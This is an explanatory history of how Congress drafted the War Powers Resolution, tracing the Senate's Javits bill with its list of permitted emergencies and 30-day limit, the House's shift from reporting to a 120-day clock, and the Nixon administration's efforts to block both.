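# The Drafting of the War Powers Resolution: Lists of Permitted Actions, Time Limits and Government AI Programs

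## What problem did Congress set out to solve?

The War Powers Resolution is a United States law that limits how long a president may keep American forces in combat without Congress's approval. Congress enacted it over President Richard Nixon's veto on November 7, 1973, as American involvement in the Vietnam War was ending. The president must consult Congress where possible before sending forces into hostilities and report to it within 48 hours afterwards. The forces must leave after 60 days, or 90 in case of military necessity, unless Congress has declared war or authorized the fighting by statute.

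The members of Congress who drafted the law worked with two devices, a list and a clock. A *list* is a statute's complete set of situations in which the executive may act without prior approval. A lease has a similar list if it lets the landlord enter the flat unannounced only for a fire, a gas leak or a burst pipe. A *clock* is a time limit after which executive action must stop unless the legislature has approved it. A shop clerk's 60-day trial works the same way if the job ends on the sixtieth day unless the owner signs a contract. The *trigger* is the event that makes a legal limit apply, such as the clerk's first morning at work. The *default* is what the law requires if the legislature does nothing before the clock runs out. In the clerk's case, the job ends. Many magazine trials have the opposite default, and the customer keeps paying unless they cancel.

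The Senate and the House both went into the final negotiation wanting a time limit on the use of force, but they disagreed about its length and about whether to include a binding list of permitted uses. The Senate's Javits bill (after Jacob Javits of New York) contained a list of permitted emergency uses of force and a 30-day limit. The House's Zablocki resolution (after Clement Zablocki of Wisconsin) had no list, and by 1973 it had a limit of 120 days. These figures come from *Legal Assessment of the War Powers Resolution* (Koffsky, 1993), a Justice Department memorandum written for the National Security Council.

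### War powers in the Constitution

Article I of the Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, raise and support armies, maintain a navy and make rules for the armed forces. Article II makes the president commander in chief. One of the Article I clauses, which the U.S. House of Representatives' *Power to Declare War* reprints in full, sets a time limit. No appropriation for the army may run longer than two years, so the army's money lapses unless Congress renews it.

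The draft before the Constitutional Convention in the summer of 1787 gave Congress the power to "make" war. On August 17 James Madison and Elbridge Gerry moved to change the word to "declare". According to Madison's notes in *The Debates in the Federal Convention of 1787*, the change would leave "to the Executive the power to repel sudden attacks." Delegates feared that Congress might be out of session, or too slow, if a foreign army landed. Pierce Butler of South Carolina wanted to give the president the whole power but found no support. Roger Sherman of Connecticut thought the executive should be able "to repel and not to commence war", and worried that the new word narrowed the power of Congress too much. The final vote was eight states to one in favor of the change.

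The exception for sudden attack was older than the Constitution. *Reasserting Congressional War Powers* (Ruhl, 2026) points out that the Articles of Confederation forbade a state to go to war without the consent of Congress unless the danger was "so imminent as not to admit of a delay". Presidents and courts later accepted the exception too. When the ruler of Tripoli declared war in 1801, Thomas Jefferson sent a squadron to protect American shipping but told Congress that the Constitution did not let a president go "beyond the line of defense" without its approval. In the *Prize Cases* of 1863, the Supreme Court upheld, by five votes to four, the blockade of Confederate ports that Abraham Lincoln had ordered while Congress was not in session. The Heritage Foundation's *The Sword and the Purse (Part 1)* quotes the majority's holding that a president has no power to start a war but is "bound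 to resist force by force" in an invasion.

Scholars still disagree about whether presidents may begin military action on their own authority. Some hold that they may, and that the power to declare war was mostly a power to trigger the legal consequences of a state of war. Others hold that only Congress may begin military action. Yet even they accept that the president has a limited power to repel sudden attacks, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Declare War Clause, Part 3* (2024).

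What counts as an attack is much less settled. An invasion of American soil plainly counts, but an attack on American soldiers or civilians in another country may or may not. The National Constitution Center describes the scope of the power as "sharply contested", although a federal court in New York had accepted force in response to an attack on citizens or property abroad as early as 1860. Anyone writing a list of permitted emergencies therefore had one item that everybody would accept, but would face disagreement over which attacks it covered.

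### Korea and the Gulf of Tonkin

Congress has declared war eleven times, in five wars, and last did so in 1942. Before the Korean War, presidents had often sent troops abroad without a declaration, but on a much smaller scale. When North Korean forces crossed into the South in June 1950, Harry Truman ordered American forces to intervene. The United Nations Security Council authorized a military response. Truman never asked Congress for a declaration of war or any other authorization, and Congress never passed one.

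When some members of Congress objected, the State Department answered with a memorandum calling the conflict an "international police action" to enforce the Security Council's resolutions. It listed 85 earlier occasions on which presidents had sent forces overseas without express approval. These included chases after pirates, and none came near the size of the Korean War, in which more than 5.7 million members of the U.S. armed forces took part and the country suffered more than 36,000 casualties (Congressional Research Service, *The Declare War Clause, Part 7*, 2024). Nobody tested Truman's theory in court, and Congress extended the draft and paid for the war. According to the historian Mary Dudziak's *The Unhappy Legal History of the War Powers Resolution* (2023), government lawyers then began to cite Korea itself as a precedent. Dudziak calls their method reliance on the "gloss of history",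 meaning that they treat one president's act as evidence of the next one's power to do the same.

Congress did vote on using force in Vietnam. On August 4, 1964, Lyndon Johnson announced that North Vietnamese boats had twice attacked American ships in the Gulf of Tonkin. Three days later Congress passed a joint resolution supporting the president's determination to "take all necessary measures to repel any armed attack" on American forces and to prevent further aggression. Only two senators voted against it. A National Security Agency study that became public in 2007 concluded that the second attack had never happened. The captain of the destroyer involved had cabled his doubts at the time, but Defense Secretary Robert McNamara did not pass them on to Johnson.

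The resolution's last section probably matters more for what Congress did later than the better-known false report does. In the text that the National Archives' *Tonkin Gulf Resolution (1964)* reproduces, the authority had no end date. It would expire when the president judged the region secure, or earlier if both chambers voted to end it, so it continued unless the president or Congress acted. The resolution was also broad, and Johnson joked that it was like "grandma's nightshirt" because it covered everything. Congress could have withdrawn it at any time by a vote that no president could veto, but left it in place for more than six years.

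The repeal of the Gulf of Tonkin Resolution in January 1971 changed little. Johnson had always maintained that the Constitution alone gave a president enough authority for the war, and executive branch lawyers had relied on both the resolution and the president's own powers. Nixon signed the repeal and continued the air war, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Declare War Clause, Part 8* (2024).

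### The National Commitments Resolution and Cambodia

J. William Fulbright, chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, made the first organized attempt to get the power back. In July 1967 he introduced a resolution on "national commitments", the phrase that administrations had used to explain why the country had to fight in Vietnam. *The National Commitments Resolution of 1969* (Collier, 1970), a study for the Library of Congress, follows the resolution through its drafts. The committee's version of November 1967 called for affirmative action by Congress before American forces entered hostilities on foreign territory, except to repel an attack on the United States or to protect American citizens or property. In the accompanying report, the committee also urged Congress to put a time limit on any future authorization of force. Both devices of the 1973 resolution, a list of permitted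 actions and a time limit, had therefore been proposed well before anyone introduced a war powers bill.

The full Senate did not vote on that version. In 1969 the committee went back to Fulbright's simpler text, which had no exceptions. Senators Karl Mundt and Thomas Dodd then offered a substitute that restored the two exceptions and added a third, for "a direct and immediate threat to the national security". The Senate rejected it, 50 to 36. A president who wanted to use force could find such a threat in most crises, so the third exception would have left the rule with little effect.

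On June 25, 1969, the Senate adopted the resolution by 70 votes to 16. It declared that a national commitment results only from action by both branches, through a treaty, a statute or a concurrent resolution. But it expressed only "the sense of the Senate", an opinion that bound nobody, and the House had no part in it. The Nixon administration had opposed even this, doubting that anyone could reduce such varied situations to "precise rules". Senator Gale McGee, voicing the committee's minority view, made the more damaging point that the resolution failed in its purpose because it did not bind the president.

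Ten months later, on April 30, 1970, Nixon sent ground troops into eastern Cambodia without asking Congress. William Rehnquist, then a Justice Department lawyer and later chief justice, defended the operation as "short of war" and the kind of tactical decision that commanders in chief traditionally make. The troops were out by June 30, but American bombing of Cambodia continued. The Senate voted 58 to 37 to forbid spending on American forces or combat activity there after July 1, but the House did not agree. In January 1971, half a year after the last ground troops had left, a narrower ban became law that covered ground troops and advisers but not aircraft.

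According to Koffsky, Congress took the operation in Cambodia as proof that Nixon, like Johnson before him, saw no need for its express consent, and this supplied the "initial impetus" for war powers legislation. The 1969 resolution had only stated an opinion, and the Foreign Relations Committee remarked in 1973 that the executive had "ignored" it, so another such statement would not be enough.

### What it takes to bind a president

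To bind a president, Congress must pass a law, which means the House and Senate, which often want different things, must pass the same text. If they pass different versions, one chamber can accept the other's changes, or both can send members to a conference committee, which negotiates a single text for each chamber to accept or reject. Earlier war powers bills, those of 1972, failed in conference. A text that passes both chambers goes to the president, and if the president vetoes it, it becomes law only if two-thirds of those voting in each chamber vote to override.

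A joint resolution must pass both chambers and go to the president, who can veto it. Once enacted, it has the same force as any other law. A concurrent resolution also needs a majority in both chambers but never goes to the president, so the president cannot veto it. In 1973, the House wanted Congress to be able to call troops home early by concurrent resolution, while the Senate bill required a joint resolution. The Congressional Research Service's *War Powers Resolution* (2025) explains that the Supreme Court in effect ruled out the House's method in 1983 because such measures bypass the president.

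The summer of 1973 showed how high the bar of two-thirds is. The United States and North Vietnam had signed a peace agreement in January, and the last American troops had left South Vietnam by March, but the bombing of Cambodia continued. In June Congress attached a rider to a supplemental spending bill that would have stopped the money for it immediately. Nixon vetoed the bill on June 27. Nixon (1973), in *Veto of the Supplemental Appropriations Bill*, argued that a total halt would remove the Communists' incentive to negotiate. The House voted the same day, and Voteview's *93rd Congress > House > Vote 212*, from a database of congressional roll calls, gives the result as 241 to 172 for overriding. That was a comfortable majority and 35 votes too few. (The War Powers Resolution itself would clear the same bar in the House that November with four votes to spare.)

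But Nixon still needed the money. Nine government agencies were about to run out of funds for salaries, as he acknowledged in his veto message. The two sides settled on a later date and a wider area. On July 1, Nixon signed two laws that barred spending, from August 15, 1973, on American combat in, over or off the shores of North Vietnam, South Vietnam, Laos or Cambodia. The bombing stopped on August 15. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Restrictions on U.S. Military Operations in Vietnam, Cambodia, Laos, Somalia* suggests that funding cutoffs in these years may have changed executive plans more than other restrictions did.

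The cutoff ended U.S. combat, which the repeal of the Tonkin resolution had failed to do. But it came more than three years after the troops went into Cambodia, covered only one region, and depended on a budget deadline that happened to fall at the right moment. Without such a deadline, opponents of a war needed two-thirds of both chambers to override a veto, so a president could continue the war with the support of just over a third of one chamber. If Congress did nothing, the fighting went on for as long as the money lasted.

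The House Foreign Affairs Committee wrote in 1973 that the balance of authority over war had "swung heavily to the President in modern times", which puts the fault mainly with presidents. The legal scholar John Hart Ely, whom Koffsky quotes for a "more cynical view", thought that Congress had been dodging its duty since 1950. Members had let presidents take the lead, without approving or disapproving, while they waited to see how each war played politically. In Ely's view, Congress used the War Powers Resolution to try to force itself to decide. The record fits Ely's explanation at least as well as the committee's. Congress funded the Korean War without authorizing it, and left the Tonkin resolution in force for years when a simple majority in each chamber could have ended it. A list of permitted actions could help restrain presidents who go too far, because it specifies beforehand when they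 may act alone. It does little about a Congress that would rather not vote. A time limit addresses that problem better, because once it expires, the president needs Congress's approval to continue the war.

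## What did the Javits bill permit a president to do?

Section 3 of the Javits bill listed the situations in which a president could send American forces into hostilities without a declaration of war. A president who sent them without a declaration in any other situation would break the law immediately. Section 5 limited the listed actions to 30 days, unless Congress voted to let the fighting continue or one of two narrow exceptions applied.

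### The four clauses of section 3

The first clause allowed the president to repel an attack on the United States or its territories and possessions, to retaliate for one, and to "forestall the direct and imminent threat" of one. According to the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *War Powers* (1973), the report that accompanied the bill, some people thought the power to repel already included the power to forestall. The committee spelled it out anyway so that neither Americans nor a possible aggressor could be in doubt. Alexander Bickel, a Yale law professor who testified for the bill, gave the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 as an example of such a threat. He did not object to the power to forestall as long as everyone understood it as "a reactive, not a self-starting affirmative power".

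The second clause dealt with attacks on American forces abroad. Here too the president could repel an attack or forestall an imminent one, but could not retaliate. The committee wanted to keep a small incident, or a blunder by a local American commander, from growing into a war. The president could not seize a country because somebody had attacked a Marine guard at the embassy there, or send out search-and-destroy missions in response to a raid on the sentries at an air base.

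The third clause let the president rescue American citizens in danger abroad or on the high seas. The president first had to establish that the local government could not protect them or was itself the threat. American forces could then get people out safely, but could pursue no other aim. The committee called this a deliberate departure from nineteenth-century gunboat diplomacy.

Everything else fell under the fourth clause, which required "specific statutory authorization", meaning a law that expressly permitted the particular use of force. Most of the clause consisted of rules about what did not count as such a law, and nearly all of them came out of Vietnam:

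- Money for the armed forces did not count. A federal appeals court, in *Orlando v. Laird*, had treated military spending bills and the extension of the draft as implied approval of the war.
- Treaties did not count, whether old or new, unless Congress passed a separate law to carry them out. The Senate alone consents to treaties, and the sponsors wanted the House to vote on going to war as well.
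- A future resolution like the one on the Gulf of Tonkin would count only if it specifically authorized sending forces into hostilities and specifically exempted them from the bill's other rules.
- Military advisers needed authorization too, if they commanded, coordinated or accompanied foreign troops in combat. The American ground war in South Vietnam had begun with advisers on patrol.

The bill did not restrict the movement of forces in itself. In the July 1973 debate, reproduced in the Congressional Record (1973), Javits answered 25 written objections from Barry Goldwater of Arizona, the bill's leading opponent in the Senate. Several of his answers show what the sponsors thought the bill allowed. A president could still move the fleet into the eastern Mediterranean as a show of force, as Nixon had during the Jordanian crisis of 1970, provided that hostilities were not imminent. Troops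 could storm a hijacked airliner once it had landed. But a president would have to ask Congress before using warships to escort American fishing boats through disputed waters or using force to defend American business abroad.

### The thirty-day limit

The 30 days began when forces entered hostilities or a situation in which hostilities were plainly imminent. Section 4 also required the president to report promptly to Congress, but the start of the 30 days did not depend on the report, so a president could not delay the deadline by failing to report.

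The Senate Committee on Foreign Relations admitted that the 30-day figure was "in a sense" arbitrary. Members wanted Congress to take part early enough for its decision to matter, but late enough to have the facts. They thought it quite possible that most operations on the list would be over well before the deadline.

If Congress did nothing, the operation had to stop after thirty days. Extending that period or ending it sooner required a new law, and the president could veto a bill to end it sooner. A small group of senators might also end an operation by filibustering an extension until the thirtieth day. Section 7 therefore gave bills to extend or shorten the period priority over other business, so that neither a committee nor a filibuster could block a vote.

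Without a vote by Congress, fighting could continue past the deadline in two cases. The first was if an armed attack on the United States had made it physically impossible for Congress to meet. The second was if the president certified in writing that "unavoidable military necessity" concerning the troops' safety required them to go on fighting while they made a prompt withdrawal. The second exception applied only to operations under the first two clauses, which did not cover evacuations. The committee insisted that it was for the brief period soldiers under fire needed to get out, not for a withdrawal that a president had timed to suit a wider strategy.

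Fulbright submitted the report as chairman but attached a dissent calling this exception "a loophole so gaping as to nullify the 30-day limitation entirely". He pointed out that Nixon had justified four more years of war in Vietnam by citing the safety of the troops. The House bill had no such exception, and although Fulbright much preferred 30 days to the House's 120, he thought the House limit would hold better.

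The deadline applied to every action on the list, even the defense of American soil. Sam Ervin of North Carolina said that he could not in good conscience support a bill under which a president needed permission to go on repelling an invasion after a month. The committee answered that if Congress was able to meet, it would surely back the defense of the country. If it refused, the most likely explanation was that the supposed attack, or threat of one, was not genuine. On this view, the deadline also let Congress check the president's initial judgment that the facts fitted one of the clauses, by deciding a month later whether it believed the president.

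### From the first draft to the vote of 1972

Javits introduced his first war powers bill on June 15, 1970, while American troops were still in Cambodia, with Robert Dole of Kansas as cosponsor. He introduced a revised version, S. 731, in February 1971. Four other senators offered bills in the first half of 1971: Robert Taft Jr. of Ohio, Thomas Eagleton of Missouri, John Stennis of Mississippi and Lloyd Bentsen of Texas. All of the bills listed the emergencies in which a president could use military force, and all except Taft's set a limit of 30 days.

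Terry Emerson, Goldwater's legal assistant, compared the five in *War Powers Legislation* (1972), a law review article that Goldwater later had printed in the Congressional Record. Comparing Emerson's quotations from S. 731 with the 1973 bill shows how much the list changed in two years.

| Situation | S. 731 (February 1971) | S. 440 (1973) |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on the United States | Repel a sudden attack | Repel an armed attack, retaliate for it, or forestall an imminent one |
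| Attack on forces abroad | Repel it | Repel it or forestall an imminent one |
| Americans in danger abroad | Protect their lives and property | Rescue them, with no aim beyond evacuation |
| Commitments to other countries | Honor a treaty or other commitment made by both branches | Act only under a law that specifically authorizes force |

The last two rows became stricter. The list no longer included property, and a treaty was no longer enough, a rule already in Eagleton's bill. The first two rows became looser, apparently because of Stennis.

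Stennis chaired the Armed Services Committee and had one of the strongest reputations on defense in the Senate. His own bill expressly allowed a president "to prevent or defend against an imminent nuclear attack on the United States". Javits's draft spoke only of repelling a sudden attack, which could be read as requiring the president to wait until the missiles landed. In December 1971 Javits, Stennis, Eagleton and William Spong of Virginia merged their proposals into a single bill, S. 2956, which let the president forestall an imminent attack. This gave Stennis the assurance he wanted, and his cosponsorship made it hard to call the bill weak on defense. The new text also went well beyond Stennis's wording, because it covered non-nuclear threats and threats to American forces anywhere in the world.

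The Senate began debating the bill on March 28, 1972. It unanimously adopted three small amendments that the sponsors themselves had offered.

Fulbright proposed a much bigger change, which lost by 10 votes to 68. His amendment would have replaced the first three clauses with one general permission to respond to a danger that the president judged to be an emergency too urgent for Congress to authorize action in advance. It would also have barred the president from using nuclear weapons first without Congress's explicit approval. Because senators voted on both proposals together, the count does not show how many objected to the restriction on nuclear first use and how many only wanted to keep the list.

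Fulbright thought a vague permission would restrain presidents more than a precise one. A president who acted under a detailed list could point to the clause that allowed it. Without a list, he would have to act "entirely on his own responsibility", with no promise of support, and would think harder before starting. Fulbright also feared that the word "forestall" could cover a pre-emptive nuclear strike, which would be over in an hour, long before a 30-day limit applied. He was surely right about nuclear strikes, but his general claim is harder to accept, because presidents had been acting on vague constitutional authority since 1950 without showing much hesitation.

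The Senate passed the bill 68 to 16 on April 13, 1972. It went no further that year because the House had passed a very different measure and negotiators from the two chambers met only once, late in the session. Javits reintroduced the same text in January 1973 as S. 440, with 57 cosponsors.

### Soldiers out of uniform

By the time the Senate took up the bill again in July 1973, Eagleton had decided that he and the other sponsors had left a serious gap in it. Section 3 applied only to the armed forces, so the president could still use civilians to fight.

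This had already happened in Laos. Sometime before 1961 the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had begun to organize and advise Meo tribesmen there. Fulbright estimated that the agency's army eventually reached 30,000 to 36,000 men. Most of Congress knew nothing about it. American civilian pilots under contract to an airline associated with the CIA flew in the air war. A remark by William Colby, Nixon's nominee to run the agency, prompted Eagleton to act. Colby had told a Senate committee that in Laos "It was important that the U.S. not be officially involved in the war." Eagleton reasoned that a law restricting only soldiers would give future presidents a new reason to send civilians.

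Eagleton's amendment treated certain civilians as members of the armed forces for the purposes of the bill. It covered anyone a government agency employed, hired under contract or directed, if that person fought in a foreign country or advised forces fighting there. Eagleton said he had drafted it not to affect ordinary intelligence gathering.

The senators who opposed him conceded most of his argument. Edmund Muskie of Maine, who was managing the bill on the floor, agreed that deep down he would like to vote for the amendment, but only as part of a different bill and at a better time. Stennis, who was ill, sent a letter that Muskie read aloud. In it, Stennis promised that the Armed Services Committee would review the whole law on the CIA, and warned that extra provisions might lose the votes needed to override a veto.

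Javits objected to the amendment's text as well as its timing. He argued that "any person" would include foreigners, and asked whether it would have covered Oleg Penkovsky, the Soviet colonel who passed secrets to the CIA. He added that no agency outside the armed forces had much fighting power, and that even in Laos the Air Force had eventually had to provide the air support. Eagleton replied that the Air Force arrived three years after the CIA, when the United States was already committed. Eagleton had much the stronger argument about Laos, and a narrower definition could have solved the drafting problem. The Senate rejected the amendment, 34 to 53, mostly on a judgment about how much the bill could include and still get past Nixon.

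Fulbright's proposal on where troops were stationed in peacetime also failed. It would have required the president to notify Congress when major units moved to a new region, and would have let Congress reverse the move by concurrent resolution. He quoted the constitutional historian Raoul Berger, who had warned that presidents would go on placing forces "in hot spots that invite attack", as with the destroyer *Maddox* in the Gulf of Tonkin. This was a weakness in the second clause in particular, because it let the president defend American forces wherever they were, and the president chose where to put them.

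Eagleton did win one substantive change, the removal of an exemption for any hostilities already under way when the bill became law. The exemption was meant for Indochina, and Eagleton called it an anachronism because Congress had just set August 15 as the end of American combat there. Javits, Stennis and Muskie accepted the change with some reluctance (Congressional Record, 1973).

The Senate passed S. 440 the same day, July 20, 1973. Voteview's *93rd Congress > Senate > Vote 303* gives the result as 72 to 18, well over the two-thirds needed to override a veto.

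### The argument over writing the powers down

The bill listed the president's powers, although its aim was to protect those of Congress. Javits and his allies took the reasoning for this largely from Bickel, who thought it impossible to define Congress's powers without first defining the president's. Bickel told the committee that drawing a line means that "one must state what is on both sides". Javits told the Senate that nobody had defined this boundary since the founding of the republic, and that the previous two decades had shown the harm in leaving it vague. He described the bill as a procedure for going to war, neutral about which wars were wise.

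Goldwater objected to the list because he believed the Constitution already let a president use force against any foreign danger. He counted almost 200 occasions on which presidents had done so without a declaration of war. In his view, the bill tried to foresee every emergency, which the founders had not felt wise enough to do. The Nixon administration also complained that a list would "freeze" the division of powers. Javits answered that lawmakers have to work from experience and not from "hypothetical unknowns". If a danger arose that the list did not cover, the president could ask Congress for authority under the fourth clause.

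The committee went further, writing that the list allowed a president to act in "almost any conceivable genuine national emergency", so much so that some members worried it gave too much away. This was a reasonable reply to Goldwater, but it left the sponsors open to the opposite criticism, because the list seemed to forbid less with each emergency they showed it covered.

On the day of the final vote, James Abourezk of South Dakota, who had originally cosponsored the bill, told the Senate that it "expands, rather than contracts" the president's power to make war. He read the Constitution as allowing a president to act alone only to repel a sudden attack on the country. Presidents had since claimed much more power. If Congress wrote some of those claims into law in order to limit them, he argued, it would be admitting that they were valid.

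Abourezk cited impoundment, a president's refusal to spend money that Congress has appropriated, as a recent parallel. Nixon had impounded more than $15 billion, and most senators considered the practice unconstitutional. As a first step, Congress had required the president to give notice of each refusal. Officials at his budget office promptly claimed that, by requiring notice, Congress had recognized impoundment as legal.

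Abourezk also doubted that the 30-day limit would work. He predicted that thirty days into a war, the president would tell the public that American soldiers were in danger, and he said no legislature in history had refused to support its troops in that situation. If Congress did refuse, the president would certify that the fighting had to continue to protect the troops during their "prompt disengagement". Goldwater had also warned of abuse, suggesting that a president with only 30 days might resort to total war. Javits had replied that it was not feasible to legislate on the assumption that presidents would act in bad faith. That may be an adequate answer to Goldwater, but it is a poor answer to Abourezk because distrust of presidents was the reason for the bill.

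### Cambodia under section 3

Abourezk's main example was the 1970 invasion of Cambodia. If S. 440 had been law that April, and the war in South Vietnam had itself been lawful, the only question would have been whether the move across the border was lawful.

Nixon could not have used the first clause, because nobody had attacked the United States, or the third, because the troops were not evacuating anyone. Under the fourth, he could have cited the Gulf of Tonkin Resolution, which was still in force, though lawyers could have argued about whether its wording was specific enough. But seven weeks earlier, the State Department had told the Senate that the administration did not rely on that resolution for its policy in Vietnam.

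Abourezk had a strong case under the second clause. American forces were stationed in neighboring South Vietnam, and the administration said the operation was necessary to "forestall" attacks on them, the same word the bill used. Abourezk concluded that the bill would only let a president claim "explicit congressional authorization" for such an attack next time. In his dissent, Fulbright had made the same point about Cambodia and about the 1971 operation in Laos.

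The text gave the sponsors grounds to reply. The threat had to be "direct and imminent", which is hard to say of enemy bases that had been across the border for years. The clause also left out retaliation, and the committee had expressly ruled out search-and-destroy missions in answer to a raid on a base, which is close to what the troops did in Cambodia. A careful judge might well have found that the operation went beyond the second clause, but the question might never have reached a judge. The president would decide whether a threat was imminent, using intelligence that Congress had not seen, and would have to justify the decision only afterwards, in the report to Congress. Goldwater had objected that the Supreme Court treated the use of troops as a political question and would not rule on it, and Javits's written answer did not name anyone else who would.

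The thirty-day limit would probably have made more difference. Counted from April 30, it would have expired on May 30, a month before the last ground troops left. Section 5 would have required both chambers to approve continuing the operation, so the Senate could have ended it by declining to act. In 1970 the Senate voted to cut off the money, but this achieved nothing because stopping the operation also required the House. Nixon could still have used the exception for safe withdrawal and presented the whole of June as the withdrawal, since the troops were gone within two months anyway.

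None of the four clauses, however, fits the bombing of Cambodia in the spring and summer of 1973, and anyone could have seen that without secret intelligence. By then the last American troops had left South Vietnam and Congress had repealed the Gulf of Tonkin Resolution. The Senate Committee on Foreign Relations observed that the government could no longer explain the bombing as protection for American soldiers. The list was therefore not as empty as Abourezk claimed, since it could have ruled out a war in a place where the United States had no troops to defend. It was weakest where American forces were already nearby, because a president could nearly always find some threat to them. By Abourezk's count, the United States had about 2,000 bases and military detachments around the world.

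## Why did the House prefer reporting, and how did it come to add a time limit?

The House first asked for much less than the Senate did. In June 1970, while American troops were still in Cambodia, a Foreign Affairs subcommittee under Clement Zablocki opened hearings on war powers, and by August it had approved a text. H.J. Res. 1355 urged presidents to consult Congress "whenever feasible" before involving American forces in armed conflict, and to keep consulting while the conflict lasted. It also required a written report whenever a president, without prior authorization, committed forces to armed conflict, sent combat-equipped troops to another country or substantially enlarged the forces already there. The resolution set no time limit, so a president who had reported could continue the operation indefinitely. The House passed it by 288 votes to 39 on November 16, 1970. The Senate took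 no action, and the measure lapsed at the end of the session.

The first section did describe the president's own authority, which included defending "the United States and its citizens" without formal approval from Congress. Unlike the list in the Javits bill, it did not forbid a president to act in other situations. Even so, the Nixon administration tried to widen it. Many of the administration's papers on the subject appear in *The Nixon Administration and War Powers Legislation*, a chapter of the State Department's *Foreign Relations* series. In August 1970 David Abshire, the assistant secretary of state for congressional relations, wrote that the administration had asked the subcommittee to add the defense of "vital interests" and been refused. A president can call almost anything a vital interest, so the addition would have made the section useless as a limit. Abshire proposed trying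 again in the full committee. If that failed, the administration could put on record its reading that the section was not exhaustive.

Zablocki introduced a similar measure, H.J. Res. 1, in January 1971, and the House passed it by voice vote on August 2. Abshire told the White House the next day that the measure had "only one operative provision", the duty to report. Everything else was a declaration or an opinion. The measure required the president to report "promptly", with no fixed number of hours, and exempted deployments purely for supply, repair, training or humanitarian work.

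### What the White House would accept

At a news conference in June 1969, Nixon had explained why he disliked anything stronger than a reporting requirement. He cited Dwight Eisenhower's intervention in Lebanon in 1958 and the planes that Lyndon Johnson sent to rescue missionaries in the Congo in 1964. Nixon said that neither president had time to consult Congress, and that consultation would also have tipped off the enemy in Lebanon. A duty to report afterward would not have hindered either operation. Abshire thought such a duty was unnecessary because presidents already informed Congress promptly, but he did not consider it an unreasonable burden.

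Zablocki's resolution was also useful to the administration against stronger bills. Abshire argued in 1970 that by backing it the administration "would draw off support from more restrictive legislative proposals". In February 1971 John Lehman, a National Security Council aide, prepared Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, for a breakfast with Javits. Lehman called the Javits bill "absolutely unacceptable" and recommended that Kissinger suggest the Zablocki resolution instead. That June Kissinger and John Dean, the president's counsel, reminded Nixon that they had managed to "defuse the issue" the year before by helping Zablocki's bill.

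The administration also tried to delay legislation. Nixon agreed to support a proposal by Senator J. Glenn Beall of Maryland for a commission to study the question and report by January 1973, after the next presidential election. When the Javits bill came out of committee in December 1971, Lehman described the plan to Kissinger as "fight and lose in the Senate, and kill it in the House", with a veto as the last resort. By January 1972 the White House hoped to stop the bill in Zablocki's subcommittee.

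But the Senate would not accept reporting alone. In April 1972 Peter Dominick of Colorado moved to replace the Javits bill with Zablocki's text and lost, 22 to 56. Zablocki wanted a law, and there would probably be none if the House insisted on its own version. Secretary of State William Rogers warned Nixon on April 28 that Zablocki might lead the House negotiators to a compromise that included a legal definition of the president's powers. The House might then find enough votes to override a veto.

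To prevent this, Rogers suggested telling Zablocki that, if all else failed, the administration could accept a resolution with some of the Javits language in it, provided that this language only expressed the sense of Congress. The version that reached Nixon in June contained a list of presidential powers, a thirty-day cutoff and a duty to report, but only the duty to report was binding. Kissinger presented this as Option 1. He recommended Option 2, which was to tell Zablocki that the president would accept no compromise that specified his war powers or put a time limit on their use. Nixon initialed Option 2.

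One of Kissinger's arguments against Option 1 was that even a nonbinding list and cutoff would "erect formidable political constraints" on a president. The executive had ignored the National Commitments Resolution, which was also nonbinding, but that resolution named no permitted situations and no number of days. Kissinger may have recognized that a president who overruns a published deadline is easier to criticize than one who neglects a general principle.

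On July 29, 1972, Kissinger asked Rogers to tell Zablocki about the decision. The published papers include no record of that conversation, but in September Rogers put the same position in writing to Zablocki's committee chairman.

The memoranda are good evidence of what the administration feared, because Nixon's aides were writing for each other and not for Congress. The aides were willing to accept a duty to report, but they wanted neither a list of permitted actions nor a time limit. The memoranda do not show which of the two they feared more, since Option 2 ruled out both together. They also do not show that either would have worked. Some of the objections concerned allies' confidence in American commitments, and others concerned whether Congress should define the president's powers at all. A president could oppose a law on those grounds even if he expected to get around it. Kissinger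 was also arguing for one option over another, which gave him a reason to make the rejected one look dangerous.

### The conference of 1972

On August 14, 1972, the House voted 344 to 13 to pass the Senate's bill, S. 2956, after replacing its text with Zablocki's. The new text substituted consultation and reporting for the Javits list and the thirty-day limit. The two versions then went to a conference committee.

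Rogers wrote to Thomas Morgan of Pennsylvania, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, on September 13, the day he expected the conference to meet. He praised the House bill as "fully consistent" with the Constitution and urged Congress not to go beyond it. He argued that a president may defend American territory for as long as necessary, so the Senate's thirty-day time limit was "clearly unconstitutional". He also objected to the Senate's list of permitted actions, arguing that the Constitution had already divided the war powers and that anyone who wanted to change the division should propose an amendment.

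His argument against a time limit was strong, but it applied only to an attack on the United States itself. It was not a reason to reject a limit that covered only fighting abroad, and the House wrote a limit of that kind the following year.

The conference ended without agreement, which the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations blamed on the late date and on bills "markedly different in content and scope". The White House had hoped for this result. The *Foreign Relations* papers show that Kissinger had described a deadlock that prevented any bill as "the best possible outcome". It is less clear that the White House caused the deadlock. Zablocki had already said in the spring that the bills were too far apart for his own to prevail, and the Senate's negotiators, with a large majority behind them, had little reason to accept a bill that only required reports.

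### The resolution of 1973

When Kissinger recommended Option 2, he acknowledged that Zablocki might feel the administration was using him to prevent any bill at all, and might then accept the Javits formula and work for a two-thirds majority. In 1973 Zablocki did accept half of the formula, the time limit. Resentment may have played a part, but he had other reasons. Reporting alone had failed in two successive Congresses, and the House could offer the Senate a time limit without defining the president's powers.

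The House had also become less willing to leave the war to Nixon. On May 10, 1973, it refused to let the Defense Department transfer money to pay for the bombing of Cambodia and Laos. On June 25, the day the House began debating the new war powers resolution, Bella Abzug of New York called the refusal the House's first decisive action against the policy (Congressional Record, 1973).

By then the Foreign Affairs Committee had received about 37 war powers proposals. According to the Congressional Record, Zablocki's subcommittee heard 16 witnesses, eight of them members of the House, over six days and then took four sessions to agree on a draft. The subcommittee approved H.J. Res. 542 by 9 votes to 1, and the full committee approved it by 31 to 4. Zablocki gave much of the credit to Paul Findley, an Illinois Republican who had worked with him on war powers for about three years. Zablocki said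 the reporting section and a provision for ending a war early were entirely the result of Findley's efforts.

The new resolution directed the president to consult congressional leaders and committees before committing forces and regularly afterward. It replaced "promptly" with a 72-hour deadline for the report. The president then had to end the commitment within 120 days unless Congress had declared war or specifically authorized the commitment. Congress could end it sooner by concurrent resolution. Like the Javits bill, the resolution gave war powers bills priority over other business. It applied to commitments in progress as well as new ones.

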